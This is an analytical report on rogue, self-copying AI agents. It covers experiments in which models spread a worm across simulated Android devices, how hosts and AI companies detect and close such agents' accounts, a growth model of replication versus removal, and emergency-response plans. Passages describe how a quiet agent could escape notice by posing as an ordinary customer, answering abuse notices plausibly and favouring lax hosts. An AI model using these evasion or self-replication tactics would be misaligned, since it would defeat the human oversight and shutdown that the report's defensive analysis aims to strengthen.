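In an Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman examined whether something similar could happen on household devices, without data-centre hardware. They tested parts of the process separately. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which the researchers split an openly published model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, but together they ran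 it slowly. In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

To test spreading, the researchers built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. Only one of the openly published models, larger than the household-scale ones, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. They improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones, and success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later generations.

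Zhou and Freeman then extrapolated from the recent progress of small models and estimated that one would match the larger model by the end of 2026. Small self-copying models might follow soon after. However, a small model that matches the larger one on a simplified test may still be unable to spread across real homes.

The researchers simplified the experiment substantially. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that they removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the worm, that they told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline suggested. He is right that no small model completed the process. The researchers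 showed only that a model could run on real TV boxes, while the spreading took place on simulated devices.

Lacking a login is less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least for cheap gadgets. In 2016 a worm called Mirai, which used no AI, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely because their owners had never changed the factory password.

### Why a household worm might be hard to shut off

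Zhou and Freeman argue mainly that a worm carrying its own model would have no central point to switch off. A cloud provider can close an account, and an AI company can stop serving its model to a scaffold-only agent, but the worm would depend on neither. Its copies would run in many homes, on devices whose owners rarely check them. The worm could also work out how to use devices it had not encountered before, whereas ordinary malware can generally use only those its programmers prepared it for.

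The worm's slow spread would partly make up for this. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two, provided nobody intervened and the worm didn't run out of vulnerable devices. Defenders would have weeks to respond, but to stop the growth they would have to clean up half of the infected devices every three days.

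A million TV boxes could run only about 67,000 agents if each agent's model needed 15 boxes. The agents would all be slow, and unplugging a single box might be enough to stop one.

Some press reports treat the household worm as a variation on a familiar problem. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), quoting a report from Ars Technica, also compares it with Mirai, but adds that an AI worm could tailor its attack to each target. If the comparison holds, the usual defences, such as unique passwords and current security updates, should also make devices harder for an AI worm to enter.

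Critics of the Palisade study made a similar argument about company networks. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that copying that much data across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared test environments like the study's to "soft jelly" and said that even medium monitoring could change the outcome. But Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks AI is quickly approaching the point where a rogue model could copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down.

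The argument about traffic is convincing for large models in well-run companies but weaker for small models in homes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes, and compression can make it smaller. Few households monitor their networks. An internet provider might notice, since a TV box normally receives far more data than it sends. If the copies downloaded their weights from a public library of models, the library's operator might spot unusual requests, though other sites may hold the same files.

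Many botnets take orders from servers that their operators rent, so hosts and registrars can disrupt them by shutting down those servers or suspending the domains. This traditional defence could fail completely against an AI worm that made its own decisions, because the worm might not need such servers. The companies that sell servers, domains and certificates would then have little to withhold, and most of the work of stopping the worm would fall to device makers, device owners and internet providers.

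Device makers have been slow to do that work voluntarily, and some governments now require it. Since April 2024, British law has banned manufacturers from giving all their smart devices the same default password. Such rules are hard to enforce against unbranded imports and don't protect insecure devices already in people's homes. Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world in which self-copying models "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

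## Finding and closing accounts after signup

An agent that rents servers depends on an account the provider can close. Shutting down the servers takes minutes. Most of the delay comes earlier, before anyone notices the misuse or while the provider's staff review a complaint.

### How a provider finds out

Many warnings about abusive accounts come from outside the provider. If a server attacks a company's website, the company can look up which provider holds the server's network address and send that provider an abuse report. At AWS, the Trust & Safety team then works out which customer is responsible.

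Hosts rely on these reports because they mostly avoid looking inside their customers' servers. The Dutch server company Worldstream has physical access to its machines but does not routinely see what customers keep on them, according to its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content and publish yearly figures. Akamai, which stores and delivers content for other companies' websites, moderates only in response to valid notices, according to its own *DSA Transparency Report 2025*.

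A host can still measure how much traffic a server sends without reading the traffic. Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026), in *Tickets to Hide*, studied a host in the Netherlands with a reputation for tolerating abuse, using records that Dutch investigators seized in 2020. The host's monitoring detected servers flooding other networks with traffic, and staff acted quickly because the floods slowed down its other customers. An agent that mostly exchanges text with a language model sends far too little traffic to be detected this way.

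Spending is another signal. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose owner had asked it to scan a small hobby network. The agent rented five large AWS servers and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. A spending alert might have led the owner, who did not want to pay, to stop the agent early, but if a rogue agent had opened the account itself, the alert would have gone to the agent.

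Payment disputes arrive later, because the owner of a stolen card may first see the charge on a monthly statement, and the bank then has to pass the dispute on to the provider. Disputes probably limit an account opened with a stolen card to weeks or months, but they do nothing about a free account or one paid for with the account holder's own money.

### From a complaint to a closed account

When AWS accepts that an abuse report concerns one of its customers, it sends the customer a notice with the relevant logs. The customer has to explain what it has done to stop the abuse from happening again. If the customer does not reply within 24 hours, AWS may block its servers or suspend its account, though customers can ask for more time. Cloudflare also asks its customers to respond to abuse reports within 24 hours.

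This procedure works well for an honest customer with a hacked server, who may not know about the hack until the notice arrives. It works less well against a rogue agent, because the agent is the customer and can write a plausible reply. The provider might then need a second complaint to find out that nothing has changed.

Worldstream publishes how long it takes to act on reports, with a separate figure for trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports must get priority under the DSA. It received only seven reports from trusted flaggers in 2025. Bijmans and colleagues calculated how long the host they studied took to tell its customers about reports.

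| Host | Period | Median time | What the host did in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldstream | 2025 | 24 hours | Acted on a report from a trusted flagger |
| Worldstream | 2025 | 48 hours | Acted on a report of any kind |
| Host studied by Bijmans and colleagues | 2011–2020 | 48 hours | Told the customer about a report |

All these times start when the report arrives, but the misuse may have begun much earlier. Also, telling a customer about a report does not close the account.

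Most reports lead to no action. Worldstream received 1,525 reports of network abuse in 2025, such as attacks, scanning and malware, and acted on 23 percent of them. Across all types of report, the most common reason for not acting was that the material was not on Worldstream's network. Many other reports lacked the details or evidence that staff needed, or concerned something already offline. Only 3 percent of unsuccessful reports failed because the customer had done nothing wrong.

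The number of reports also makes careful investigation difficult. OVHcloud, a large European host, received almost 3.3 million reports between February 17 and December 31, 2024, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, an outside transcription of the company's figures. That is more than 10,000 a day, and 72 percent of the reports fell outside the DSA's scope.

At the Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied, staff were far less interested in acting on abuse reports. They received 1.3 million in nine years and notified the customer in 2.6 percent of cases, or just under 10 percent excluding copyright complaints. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers the host had dropped for abuse, all for flooding other networks.

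This host usually acted when its business was threatened. It responded to 84 percent of the reports it received from Spamhaus about servers controlling botnets. Spamhaus publishes lists of addresses that many mail systems block. In 2011, after the host ignored it, Spamhaus had listed the host's entire network, and thousands of people could not send email. Automatic reports of failed logins from security software rarely had any effect.

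Reports of port scanning, in which a program checks other people's machines for ways in, did not make the host more responsive either, even when one customer drew 29,623 complaints within two years. An agent looking for machines to break into would probably scan first, so ignoring these reports means missing an early warning. An industry group's guidelines, which Bijmans and colleagues reproduce, also give scanning "very low" priority, so the neglect was not limited to a bad host. Hosts might reasonably raise that priority if they expected agents to do the scanning.

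### Why a quiet agent may trigger nothing

A rogue agent that sells honest translations and pays its bills gives a host, like a registrar, little reason to investigate. It has no victims to complain, sends no floods of traffic and causes no payment disputes.

Worldstream took no action on its own initiative in 2025, which suggests that hosts rarely look for problems without being asked. It based 1,641 actions on illegality and only one on its own terms and conditions. Running a copy of an openly published AI model is not usually illegal, so a report that a server contained one would give staff little to act on.

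Worldstream is stricter at signup than the large cloud providers. It checks official identity documents for individuals and company records for businesses. It may also reassess a customer whose orders change significantly, one of the few published triggers that an agent could set off by expanding quietly.

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an agent that has just started gathering resources may leave obvious traces, while a more capable one may learn to slow down and resemble a legitimate customer. Slowing down means the agent acquires fewer servers, so a provider that only notices sudden growth may still do some good by forcing agents to grow slowly.

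Providers could search harder for quiet agents, but nearly all the servers that resemble an agent's would belong to ordinary customers, the same problem investigators face when they search certificate logs. Closing accounts faster on weaker evidence would hurt those customers. One customer complained on AWS's help page that false spam reports had already interrupted its business.

### What providers tell one another

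An agent that loses its account at one provider can apply to another, which will not normally learn the card, phone number or login that the agent used at the first. After an outside report, AWS shares information only with permission from whoever controls the server, which could be the rogue agent itself.

Providers have good reasons for this caution. Customers expect privacy, and a mistake that spreads to every provider could take an innocent business offline. A shared list would also need an appeals process, which is awkward for a provider if it can't be sure that the person appealing exists.

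Blocklists such as Spamhaus's already share some information about abuse without naming anyone. They work well against repeated abuse from one address, but a new server at another host usually has a different address. For stolen accounts, GitHub shares more useful information. It scans public code for leaked credentials and alerts many of the companies that issued them, which can then cancel the credentials. An agent using one of those credentials would lose access even if nobody knew the agent existed.

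The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to connect two halves of an incident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed it. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible. Both companies were cooperating, and OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents had done. Two hosts that each held part of a rogue agent's activity would have much less information to compare.

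### Cutting off the model

An AI company can see much more of a scaffold-only agent than the agent's host can, because the company receives the text of each request. That text usually includes the agent's instructions and a record of what it has done, so the company could find any instructions to keep itself running and copy itself to new servers.

Closing the agent's account at the AI company stops every copy that uses the account, even if the copies run on different hosts. If each copy has its own account, the company has to link the accounts, perhaps through identical instructions or a shared payment method.

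Finding all the accounts can take time. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model for cyberattacks. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. The group had human operators, but a rogue agent with many accounts would present a similar problem. Any copy of the agent that had already arranged access to another model could also keep operating after the bans.

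Access to AI models is also sold through resellers. When a business rents a model through a cloud provider such as AWS, its account is with the cloud provider, and the model's developer may never see the requests. Openly published models make it harder to cut off an agent's access, because any company with enough GPUs can offer them. Cutting off access therefore works best while the strongest models are much better than the ones an agent could switch to, and while the companies selling the strongest models watch for the same behavior.

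A long-running agent is not suspicious in itself. Many businesses run agents day and night with nobody reading the output, so an AI company would need evidence about what the agent was doing or who had set it up. The company might also prefer to warn paying customers before cutting them off. A warning would help with Alice's forgotten agent, but it would give a rogue agent time to leave.

### A simple growth model

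The following model, an illustration with invented numbers, extends the earlier comparison of how fast copies start and how fast suppliers remove them. Suppose that each copy of an agent needs its own account, that each account leads to *a* new accounts per day, and that it lasts *T* days on average. Each account then leaves *R* successors:

*R* = *aT*

The number of accounts grows only if *R* is greater than 1. Signup checks lower *a*, and abuse handling lowers *T*, which includes both the time before anyone notices the agent and the time staff take to act.

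If *a* = 0.2, each account leads to a new one every five days. If accounts last ten days, *R* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and each generation has twice as many accounts as the one before.

| | Accounts last 10 days | Accounts last 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 new accounts per day | *R* = 2 | *R* = 1 |
| 0.1 new accounts per day | *R* = 1 | *R* = 0.5 |

Halving either *a* or *T* alone stops the growth, while halving both makes the population shrink. If an account is equally likely to close on any day, the number of accounts changes at a daily rate of *a* − 1/*T*. At *R* = 2, the number grows by 10 percent a day, so 100 accounts become about 2,000 in a month. At *R* = 0.5, it falls by 10 percent a day, and 100 accounts shrink to about five in the same time.

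A quiet agent has a large advantage in this model because its accounts last longer. If nobody has a reason to close an account for a year, it only has to lead to slightly more than one new account in that year for *R* to exceed 1. Even very good signup checks might not hold an agent below that rate. But growth at that rate would be slow, so there would be more time to find the agent.

Suppliers outside the controls can undo much of the work. Suppose that careful hosts have achieved the lower numbers, with *a* = 0.1 and *T* = 5, while others remain at 0.2 and 10. If copies make half their signup attempts at each kind of host, every account produces 0.05 new accounts a day at careful hosts and 0.1 a day at the others. Multiplying each rate by how long those accounts last gives:

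*R* = (0.05 × 5) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.25

The population is growing again, although half of all attempts go to hosts where *R* would be 0.5. If the agent learned to use only the lax hosts, *R* would return to 2, and the careful hosts could do nothing to lower it. Growth would then be limited only by how many servers, and especially GPUs, the lax hosts had available to rent out.

An agent with only a few copies can die out by chance. In the version of the model with random closures, a single copy with *R* = 2 has a 50 percent chance of dying out along with all its descendants, while ten independent copies have about a 0.1 percent chance of all doing so. Closing accounts before the agent has spread is therefore much more effective than closing the same number later.

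The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Money.** Every copy has to pay for its server, and a population that earns too little will stop growing whatever *R* says.
- **Several copies on one account.** An account with a high quota could run many copies, which would all stop if the provider closed it.
- **Links between accounts.** Finding one account may reveal others, so closures could come in groups.
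- **Learning.** Agents may get better at signing up, and providers at finding them, so *a* and *T* will not stay fixed.
- **Copies without accounts.** A worm on household devices would spread without signing up for anything.

### METR's argument about large populations

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which argued that no decisive barrier would prevent rogue agents from multiplying on a large scale. Agents could earn money through fraud, buy computing power from many sellers, and spread out so that the authorities would struggle to find and shut down all of them. METR was considering agents much more capable than those of 2024.

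The authors disagreed about how likely such an outcome was. The argument doesn't settle this, because an agent might be able to overcome each obstacle separately but still be unlikely to overcome them all before somebody stopped it. Signup checks are not the kind of obstacle METR was looking for, one that would be enough on its own to stop agents.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can reliably replicate. It adds that copies which evade detection or earn money more efficiently would outcompete the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a shutdown across a population of copies in the open, because no single authority covers everywhere they run. The organisation that first deployed the agent might believe it had shut down every copy while forgotten ones kept running.

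The claim about servers is too strong. Shutting down one server would hardly matter to a large population of agents, but shutting down servers faster than agents can replace them would still shrink it. The point about evolution is more worrying, because abuse teams would remove the copies that are easiest to find first and leave the harder ones. In the growth model, *T* would then rise over time even if the abuse teams got no worse.

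Sceptics reply that many copies of an agent are much easier to find than a few. More copies mean more accounts, payments and victims, and more chances for one copy to make a mistake that exposes the others. Governments that took the threat seriously could also restrict who gets data-centre GPUs, leaving agents with far less computing power than legitimate companies. Defenders of METR's position can accept much of this and still doubt that anyone could remove every copy, because some countries would have weaker controls and many GPUs are already in private hands.

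Both sides could be right. If accounts close faster as agents become more common, *R* might start above 1 and fall to 1 once the population reaches a certain size. A few agents would then survive indefinitely without becoming a large population.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems while they remain in data centres, and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. It recommends strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms. It also lists capabilities that governments would need, including finding out which hardware a rogue system is using. For a rented server, governments would depend largely on the provider, which knows which machine each account is using but not which accounts belong to the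 agent.

### Plans for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines the response to a larger incident. It finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Its main recommendations are that governments improve information sharing and track computing resources, which would need help from cloud providers, and that AI developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

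Three months later, RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) described an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it had in the scenario. They wanted faster technical analysis, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. A provider's account records could help establish who was to blame, although records for a stolen account would lead first to its innocent owner.

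Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes measures that would fall directly on infrastructure companies. He sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic a response they justify:

| Class | Examples of the response to an AI system that resists control |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Denying it computing; shutting down clusters or whole cloud regions; cutting network connections |
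| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects |

Closing one agent's account would probably fit Class 0, but shutting down a cloud region would also take every other customer there offline. Gruetzemacher argues that such a step is justified only when the incident causes roughly as much damage as the response would. A few agents quietly selling translations would do far less damage than a regional shutdown.

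Gruetzemacher also warns that a contained agent may return when normal service resumes, for example from copies of its weights on other people's devices. A provider would therefore need to find and remove the agent's files before restoring a region. But his framework doesn't cover detection or verification, so it helps a provider more with choosing what to switch off than with deciding which accounts belong to the agent.

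For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. He thinks companies could install these now with little political difficulty. A cloud provider could build one that pauses any account adding servers unusually fast until a person reviews the account. That would have helped the owner of the agent scanning the hobby network, and it would slow a self-copying agent without anyone having to prove that the agent was rogue.

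AWS's public instructions for customers who receive an abuse notice contain no separate procedure for rogue agents. Worldstream's report has no category for them either, so a complaint would have to be filed under the agent's conduct, such as network abuse, or under "other". Either company may have unpublished internal plans. A useful plan would cover saving evidence before deleting a server, closing connected accounts at the same time so that one copy of the agent could not replace another, and contacting the AI company if the agent was renting its model.
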